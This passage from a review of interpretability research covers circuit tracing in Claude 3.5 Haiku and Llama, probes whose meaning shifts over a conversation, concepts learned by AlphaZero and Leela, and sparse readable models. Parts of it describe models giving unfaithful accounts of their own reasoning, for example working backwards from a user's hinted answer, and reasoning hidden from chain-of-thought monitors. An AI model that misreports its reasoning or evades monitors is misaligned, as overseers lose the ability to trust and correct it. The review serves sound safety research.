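In one example graph, latents and prompt tokens supplied 80% of the inputs to the nodes, weighted by each node's influence. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the other 39% started at error terms. The traced share is lower because gaps accumulate over successive steps. If a fifth of the input is missing at each step, only 64% remains after two steps.

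The gaps were larger in the larger model. For the 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million latents had a reconstruction error of 11.5% with 88 latents active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million latents and 235 active per token. The models differ in more than size, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of Pythia dictionaries, but it points in the same direction.

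Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether the replacement model responds to edits as the original does. The influence of one latent on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second latent of removing the first in the original model. One layer after an edit, the changes in the two models were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences compounded over later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but had worse errors in the size of the changes.

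### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could reach the correct answer, Austin, by combining the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained latents for Dallas that fed latents for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activated latents that prompted the model to name a capital. Both groups fed latents that promoted the word "Austin". A direct path also ran from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both this shortcut and the two-step route.

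These were only hypotheses about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues edited its activations to test them. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals. They also ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and found latents for California. When they replaced the Texas latents with these, the model answered "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues redirected Gemma's answers with a similar swap, but they had to know beforehand which concept to look for, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found Texas by reading the graph.

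Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They wrote that even in these examples, the findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. An experienced user typically needs one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time for follow-up experiments.

One common cause of failure is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. When the model is asked which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers B. The graph traces this answer back to the letter B in the prompt, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that letter rather than to A or C. The patching experiments on Chinchilla explained part of this because they covered the attention heads. Error terms cause other failures. When a prompt disguised a request for malware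 with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms.

In one case study, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which latents activated on paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, then measured the overlap between translations of the same paragraph. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages that don't share an alphabet. An explanation of how the larger model handles an English sentence is therefore more likely to hold for the Chinese version, so researchers have fewer separate mechanisms to describe.

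### Circuits built from neurons

Arora and colleagues found that researchers can trace small circuits without training a replacement model. Earlier comparisons made neurons look like poor building blocks because they used the MLP's output, in which the neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

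In Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Those 200 are roughly 0.04% of the model's approximately 459,000 neurons, far fewer than a whole prediction needs. However, keeping faithfulness above 80% took about 100,000 connections between neurons.

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on the assistant version of the same model. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which Transluce had generated earlier with language models, and sorted them into six groups much like those in Haiku. Strengthening or reversing five of the six groups changed the model's answer, usually as the group's label suggested. A single neuron, which responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals, could switch the top answer from the capital to the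 state on most of 50 similar questions.

The neurons add no error terms because they are part of the original model. But the simple account of six groups is based on a hand-picked 9% of the circuit's neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Whether simple circuits explain complex behaviour

The best reason to expect these findings to extend to harder tasks is that models reuse their parts. Merullo and colleagues had found shared attention heads in two fairly similar tasks, and Lindsey and colleagues found reuse across much less similar ones. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it estimates the sum on one path and computes the last digit on another. The second path uses a latent that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same latent activated in a list of academic references,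 where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the latent for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

However, identifying the parts is not enough to explain how the model combines them. Lindsey and colleagues did not establish how Haiku detects that a reference requires addition. Explanations also become less complete as chains of reasoning get longer. If about a fifth of the input is missing at each step, as in the example graph, the explanation of a five-step chain would keep only 33% of the influence (0.8⁵). This assumes equal gaps at every step, and the gaps may be larger in unusual prompts like the disguised malware request.

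The choice of tasks creates a further bias. Researchers picked subject-verb agreement partly because even small models can do it. Changing one word, such as "key" to "keys", also changes the correct verb, which isolates one decision. Nobody has an equally clean contrast for writing a legal argument, and removing components one at a time would affect grammar, facts and style together. Arora and colleagues' method still found small circuits without paired sentences, but the task was again choosing the right verb.

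These studies therefore don't establish how the share of explainable behaviour changes with model size. The figure of one prompt in four comes from one model, depends on the researchers' judgement and covers prompts they chose.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read this text to monitor them. But the step from Dallas to Texas doesn't appear in the output. Models can also do more elaborate computations without writing them out, such as planning rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the next line. Suppressing "rabbit" made it write a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, artificially activating a latent for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues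 found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model didn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some plans.

A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent its computation. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described carrying the 1, though the graph showed the two parallel paths. In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine.

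More recent models appear to do more reasoning without writing it out. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have more control over what their reasoning reveals when asked to control it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

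This trend makes a model's outputs less informative but doesn't necessarily make its activations harder to read. In the cosine example, the written steps were misleading, but the activations revealed where 0.8 came from. Results on Haiku can't show whether the same holds for stronger models, because Haiku is much less capable than the models the institute studied. The activations also contain far more than a model can describe. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing.

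### Representations that change meaning

Circuit tracing usually assumes that a direction or latent means the same thing wherever it occurs. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this assumption mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They trained a linear probe for factual accuracy on yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each paired with both answers. They then measured a margin:

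margin = Σ [score(correct answer) − score(wrong answer)],

where the sum runs over the questions. A positive margin means that the probe generally ranks correct answers as more factual than wrong ones.

When a probe was trained in the ordinary way, its margin turned negative after a short exchange announcing that it was "opposite day", perhaps because the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, and the new probe gave the right ranking with or without the announcement.

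They then replayed whole conversations and applied this more robust probe after each turn. In one, a chatbot discussed whether it was conscious, and in another it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for general science questions hardly changed. For questions on the conversation's topic, it became negative, so the probe rated the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. This happened even though other models had written the conversations. The effect was much weaker when the text was clearly framed as science fiction.

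A monitor that checks whether a model's answers look factual could classify false statements as factual in the same conversations where the model has gone wrong. The direction may represent what is true for the role the model is playing. Marks and Tegmark had similar difficulty distinguishing truth from common belief. Lampinen and colleagues note that SAEs have the same problem, because a latent's description assumes that its meaning stays fixed throughout a context.

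Representations can also change while a model reasons. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open model trained to write long reasoning, on puzzles about stacking blocks. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles, but about a third when the actions had unrelated names, such as "attack" for "pick up". The researchers made 15 renamed versions and tracked the activations at the action words as the model reasoned.

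At first, the activations reflected the words' ordinary meanings. After about 7,000 tokens, the activations for "attack" resembled those for whatever word meant "pick up" in the other versions. Averaging these activations across versions gave a representation of the action that didn't depend on its name. Adding these representations early in new attempts raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%, which is evidence that the model uses them. The base model from which QwQ was trained showed similar changes when it read QwQ's reasoning. Kharlapenko and colleagues concluded that language models in general adapt this way, and that reasoning models simply write enough text to benefit from it.

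These changes depend more on context than on size, and the activations keep a readable structure, but reading them correctly requires knowing where in the text they occur. A latent labelled "violence" from short passages might fit that label when it responds to "attack" early in a puzzle, but mean something else thousands of tokens later. Long outputs also take a long time to trace, because each attribution graph explains a single token. QwQ wrote an average of about 16,000 tokens on one disguised version. At one hour per graph, tracing every token of one attempt would take about eight years of full-time work, so researchers would have to choose a few tokens to trace and recheck the latents' labels at each one.

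## Concepts learned by superhuman game-playing systems

Lindsey and colleagues could trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku used the concept of Texas to connect Dallas to Austin partly because people already know what Texas is. A system that outperforms every human at a task might rely on concepts that nobody has named, which would be much harder for researchers to recognise. Image classifiers and language models are a poor test of this because they learn from labels and text that people wrote, which already contain human concepts.

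Board games provide a better test. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without any human games, and it plays all three better than any person. The games also provide a ground truth. A short program can check whether a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and a strong chess program such as Stockfish can check whether a move was good. According to *PAWN* (2026), the first version of Stockfish had an estimated Elo rating of 2747, and version 18 has a rating of 3692. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, and with a gap that large, the first version would probably not win a single game out of 100.

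Parameter count matters less for these systems. The main layers of the AlphaZero network that researchers have studied contain about 24 million parameters, a fifth as many as GPT-2 small. Researchers mostly compare versions by training time and playing strength, so their results are relevant to Olah's prediction that concepts become increasingly alien above human level.

### How AlphaZero combines a network with search

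AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f(position).

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network alone can choose a move immediately, much as a strong player does by intuition.

Monte Carlo tree search then checks the network's initial assessment. It follows a promising sequence of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated, runs the network on that position, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 of these simulations per move, with more of them going to the moves that look best.

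Training moves the network's probabilities towards the results of the search. The loss includes the term

−Σ π(a) ln p(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the search gives to move a. Suppose the network gives a bishop move a probability of 10%, but the search spends half its simulations on it. Training then raises the network's probability towards 50%, and the next search starts from a better guess. Another term trains v to predict who wins.

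AlphaZero's network learns some of what its search finds. But the system's superhuman strength comes from the network and the search together, while most interpretability studies examine only the network.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They defined each concept as a function that turns a position into a number. For example, "bishop pair" is 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some concepts came from the chess engine Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The team wrote another 116.

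For each concept, they trained a sparse linear probe at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during its million training steps. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They scored probes for numerical concepts by r², the share of the variance that the probe predicts, so 1 is perfect. They also probed the raw input and the untrained network to see how much training had added.

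Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps, and then scores rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically increased over about the first ten layers and then levelled off or fell. The table gives examples, some from the longer first version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

| Concept | Where and when a probe could read it |
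|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's overall score for the position | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 steps onwards |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish 8's score for threats | Peaks in an early layer of the trained network, then drops sharply |
| Stockfish 8's score for material (the pieces each side has) | Becomes harder to read from late layers after 100,000 steps |
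| Stockfish 8's score for imbalance in material | Readable from early layers but not from the last one |
| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as the bishop | Poor even at its best |

Some concepts therefore do become less readable in late layers and late in training. The network may use the information in an early layer and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. AlphaZero, the stronger player, may also value threats differently from Stockfish 8, whose threats score combines facts about which threats exist with its programmers' judgement of how much each is worth. Probes for more specific facts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, were highly accurate.

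The probes' mistakes provide some evidence that the network and Stockfish 8 really do evaluate positions differently. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe was more favourable to White than Stockfish was, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's formula can leave out a capture like this because its search will find it, but AlphaZero's network seems to have counted it already.

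"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also tests how well human concepts predict v, the network's evaluation of a position. When the prediction used only the numbers of pieces, the weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth far more than a knight. With a wider set of concepts, material became important first, and king safety, mobility and threats became important from about 32,000 training steps.

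Kramnik described a similar order after watching different versions play each other, before he had seen the other results. The version trained for 32,000 steps beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, and he attributed this to how well it valued the pieces. The 64,000-step version won 79 of 100 games against the 32,000-step version and lost one, mainly because it evaluated king safety better. The 128,000-step version was better at judging which attacks would succeed. A human expert could therefore explain each improvement in familiar terms, but these versions come from the first eighth of training, and concepts unknown to humans would more likely appear later.

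The team looked for concepts that were not on the list, using a method that needs no labels and splits activations into recurring patterns. They could not explain most of the patterns it found in later layers, and concluded that their concepts mainly describe the earlier layers.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied AlphaZero on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. It combined probes with tests of whether the system acted on a concept. The results resembled those for chess, and AlphaZero used recognisable Hex concepts without fully mastering them. Researchers have also found human-like concepts in Stockfish's network, but this is weaker evidence that such concepts arise by themselves, because people chose the network's input features.

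### Looking ahead without a search

The 12 positions with a pending queen capture suggest that a network can anticipate future moves by itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They studied a version that uses a transformer and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and ran it without search on difficult tactical puzzles with one best line of play.

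Suppose the best line starts with a rook sacrifice and ends with checkmate on h7 on the next turn. If the network evaluates only the current move, the activations at h7 should have little influence on its choice of the sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching and found that activations at the squares of future moves had an unusually large influence on the network's choice of move. Removing a single connection through which an attention head carried information between such squares greatly reduced the network's preference for the correct move. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

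They did not work out the algorithm, and they tested only one line of play at a time. A player who searches also compares alternatives, and Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found some evidence that Leela considers more than one sequence of moves. The study also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

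Look-ahead doesn't always determine Leela's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles that Leela "forgets", where the right move appears in a middle layer but the network outputs a different one. The look-ahead mechanism still worked, but learned preferences for certain kinds of move overrode it. A researcher who found only the mechanism would predict the wrong move.

### What deeper layers and stronger play have in common

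If a network's most advanced concepts are in its late layers, human concepts should be harder to read there. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), using a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed four of its 18 layers for six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre and a well-supported knight deep in enemy territory. Probe accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% at layer 15, with chance at 50%.

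Lomasov and colleagues conclude that a model's thinking becomes less human as it gets better at chess, but they compared layers at different depths of one network, not networks of different skill. They also had at most 1,500 labelled positions from standard chess, far fewer than McGrath and colleagues, and too little data can make a concept look unreadable. Accuracy may be high in the early layers partly because those layers are still close to the raw board.

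They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, making memorised openings useless. They report that accuracy dropped by 10–20%, but their results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. This suggests that the probes relied partly on familiar patterns, though most of what they had learned still applied.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found a way to vary skill without changing the network. Maia-3 is a transformer with eight layers that imitates human players, and one of its inputs is the Elo rating it should imitate. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

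depth = Σ (layer × effect of its heads) / Σ (effect of its heads).

If the heads in layer 2 had a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1, the depth would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in 18 steps, the depth increased at every step. The total increase was 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen together, and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar moves by other pieces.

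The effect was smaller for ordinary moves but did not disappear. Even blunders, which the network considered less likely as the rating rose, moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper. The shift was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves, so puzzle difficulty did not predict its size. Stronger play therefore uses deeper layers, and Lomasov and colleagues found human concepts harder to read in the deeper layers of a different network. But Maia-3 is not superhuman, and Litman measured where computation happens, not whether people could understand it.

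In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that many of Leela's features are easy to understand at all depths. They replaced Leela's MLPs with transcoders and its attention layers with a similar sparse method. Three chess players then rated how consistent each feature was from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and single neurons 2.05.

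Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for when some features should activate and checked them by computer. One feature activated exactly where the opponent had a knight. They interpreted another as detecting a check that forces the loss of a queen or rook. The rule held 71.5% of the time when this feature activated, but the feature activated in only 11.6% of the cases that fit the rule.

The players' ratings ranged from about 1000 to 2100 Elo, well below the network's level. A feature that tracked something only a much stronger player would recognise might look inconsistent to them, so their scores can't be used to distinguish a meaningless feature from one that is too advanced for them.

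Lin and colleagues also explained one of Leela's mistakes. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that put too much weight on defensive concerns around White's g2 pawn. A network that plays at grandmaster level can therefore miss a mate in one without search, for reasons that a club player can understand.

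### Extracting concepts that people did not have

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack, which none of the studies above did. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero's search, kept those that were new and could be taught to another network, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

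They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. A gap of 75 points means that the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions are likely to involve something it learned late in training. For each position, the search provides the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejected. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in one layer's activations that separates the two:

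minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ is the same for a rejected line. Minimising the sum keeps most of v's entries at zero, and a working version also needs some margin between the two sides, because v = 0 satisfies the condition as written. When the preferred line avoids something instead of pursuing it, the inequality is reversed. Adding rejected lines that branch off one or two moves later gives more constraints and makes it less likely that v mixes several ideas.

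In the two late layers that researchers searched for concepts, AlphaZero's activations spanned more dimensions on its own games than on grandmasters' games (8,269 compared with 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 compared with 6,544 in the other). This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't.

Most of the candidates described known ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

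- *Teachability.* They collected positions that fit a concept and took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more than ones trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild v from directions found in human games, then from the same number of directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions worked better for every number they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

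Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both tests. The novelty test compares a concept only with recorded human games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely play could still pass.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in the experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

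| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

The paper gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the gains it reports match 7 of 16. Altogether, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2.

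One concept involved an odd-looking bishop move. The grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two afterwards.

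The experiment is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But given how many concepts improved and how many got worse, a standard error calculated across the 13 concepts can't be below about 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement but much weaker than the published figures suggest.

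The study with grandmasters also had no control group. In the experiment with networks, some students trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play in positions unrelated to the test concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think top players are less susceptible to this. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the team assigned them at random and each grandmaster saw only a few. Grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its play, but the results don't show that they had learned these particular concepts.

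### What Go players learned

A larger body of evidence comes from Go. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to evaluate 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good decisions.

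This suggests that large numbers of people can, over years, learn at least some of what a superhuman system knows. But most of these players studied the programs' moves and evaluations, not their activations, so their progress is not evidence that interpretability methods can find the same ideas. The study also compares different periods, so other changes in how professionals train may have contributed.

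### Refined human concepts or missing ones

One interpretation is that strong systems mostly refine concepts that people already have. AlphaZero learned roughly the conventional piece values without seeing a human game. Kramnik could describe what each stronger version had learned, and Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In the bishop example, players already knew about provoking a weakness and about sacrificing a queen. AlphaZero differs from people in emphasis, giving less weight to material and switching more readily between sides of the board. Much of its superiority could also come from search, which lets it examine many more positions than a person can without needing new concepts.

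The opposite interpretation is that probes for human ideas miss the concepts responsible for superhuman play. Most of the patterns in AlphaZero's late layers remain unexplained, and some human concepts become harder to detect in those layers and as training continues. World champions initially solved only a quarter of the puzzles illustrating AlphaZero's concepts, even though researchers had selected those concepts for being teachable. Schut and colleagues also could not say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

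The evidence for refinement is stronger for the parts of the network that researchers have explained, and there is little evidence either way about the rest. The search for new concepts reported only those that another network could learn, so its successes can't be used to estimate how many unteachable concepts exist. The search also covered only concepts represented as directions, so it would have missed any with a more complicated form.

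A more informative test would predict AlphaZero's evaluations from a fixed list of human concepts at each stage of training and measure how much the concepts fail to explain. If the unexplained part kept growing after AlphaZero passed human level, that would suggest that human concepts leave out something important. If it stayed flat, most of the later gains probably came from applying familiar concepts better. McGrath and colleagues fitted predictions like these, but they focused on how the weights of individual concepts changed.

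### From board games to models trained on text

Language models learn mainly from human writing, so they should contain more human concepts than AlphaZero does, and their internals are less likely to be mostly alien. Models that also learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers are more like AlphaZero, because they are rewarded when a solution works, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

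The methods are harder to transfer to language models. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to get pairs of good and bad plans, and its stronger versions to judge the students. A language model usually produces one answer and keeps no record of rejected alternatives. Researchers could generate several answers and compare the best with the worst, but they would have no equivalent of a chess engine to rank legal arguments or business plans. It would also be much harder to write a rule that checks whether a feature means what its label claims.

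Results about how the networks compute may not transfer either. Jenner and colleagues warned that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models, partly because chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. They consider their results an existence proof that networks can learn complex algorithms without training designed to produce them. Haiku planned rhymes in advance, which suggests that language models look ahead to some extent. Litman's finding about depth has less support in language models. Hu, Zhou and Zhang reported in 2025 that harder mathematics problems did not make Qwen models use deeper layers.

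Teaching would also be slower in most other fields. A grandmaster can try a new idea in dozens of positions in an afternoon and check each attempt against an engine. A doctor who learned a new diagnostic concept from a model might have to wait years to find out whether it helped patients, and a misunderstanding could go unnoticed in the meantime.

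## Training models to be readable

The networks described so far were trained only to perform well, and researchers had to interpret whatever internals resulted. Developers can also change a model's design or training so that its internals are easier to read from the start. This usually makes the model weaker or more expensive, so it helps with large systems only if these drawbacks stay manageable as models grow.

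### Softmax linear units

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic changed the function that turns an MLP neuron's input into its activation. Their replacement, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), is

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. Softmax converts the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. If four neurons receive 4, 1, 0 and 0, they output about 3.7, 0.05, 0 and 0. If all four receive 1, each outputs only 0.25. A network that spreads a feature over many neurons therefore loses most of the signal, which gives it a reason to dedicate a neuron to the feature.

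Members of the team then read texts that strongly activated 600 neurons, half from ordinary models and half from SoLU models, without knowing which was which. They quickly found a clear interpretation for 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons. The models had between 1 and 64 layers, and the largest had 50 billion parameters.

By itself, SoLU made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater in larger models. Adding a normalization step, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size, restored the performance, but the team suspected that it did so partly by undoing SoLU's effect. When no neuron is strongly active, rescaling enlarges the weak activations that SoLU had shrunk, and the model can use them to store features spread over many neurons. These features may be harder to find than in an ordinary model, and a researcher who looked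 only at the easily interpreted neurons could miss them.

### Transformers made mostly of zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models to predict Python code while limiting the connections between each model's parts. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places. Most of the models had eight layers.

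Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for each task, they used a learned pruning procedure to search for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one entry of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. Pruning freezes each deleted node at its average activation on ordinary text. The size of the circuit is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, that connect the remaining nodes. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense ones.

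The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the final token.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list too early. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar capability. Predicting a failure the researchers had not yet seen is stronger evidence for the explanation than its plausibility alone. But the bracket circuit is much more entangled with the rest of the model than the quotation circuit is. Its main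 channels have 283 edges, compared with 41 for the quotation circuit, and the team doubted that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

### Wider models and the price of sparsity

Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its text predictions and shrank its circuits. Doubling the width quadruples the number of positions in a weight matrix, so the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways. It also doubles the number of neurons, so each has half as many connections on average.

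However, "larger" here means having more weights set to zero. Adding nonzero weights improves predictions but makes circuits bigger. The team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability, partly because of hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units, which can handle scattered nonzero weights efficiently. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap, but that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

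### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

A circuit could do a task by itself but work differently from the full model. Freezing the other nodes at their averages removes variation that the model might depend on. A stricter test would replace them with activations from random texts, and Gao and colleagues found this much harder to pass. Deleting a circuit did badly damage performance on its task, which shows that the model needs those nodes but not that it uses them as described. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's computations.

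*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, each of which can belong to many circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as Pythia 70M. This supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read, but it doesn't show whether a particular pruned circuit is faithful.

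Scaling to complex behaviour is a separate problem. In a comment on Gao's 2025 forum announcement of the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could handle circuits for something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons and attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in capable models to produce extremely large circuits, which people might need AI tools to understand. They also accept that some behaviour may have no simple description.

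### Predictions built from named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, leaves the transformer's layers dense and adds a readable stage at the end. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe this stage, the concept module. It splits the final vector h at each token into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts, each with a name and a description. The second, u, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is the remainder of h. The score for each possible next token is a dot product with h, so it splits exactly into contributions from the three parts.

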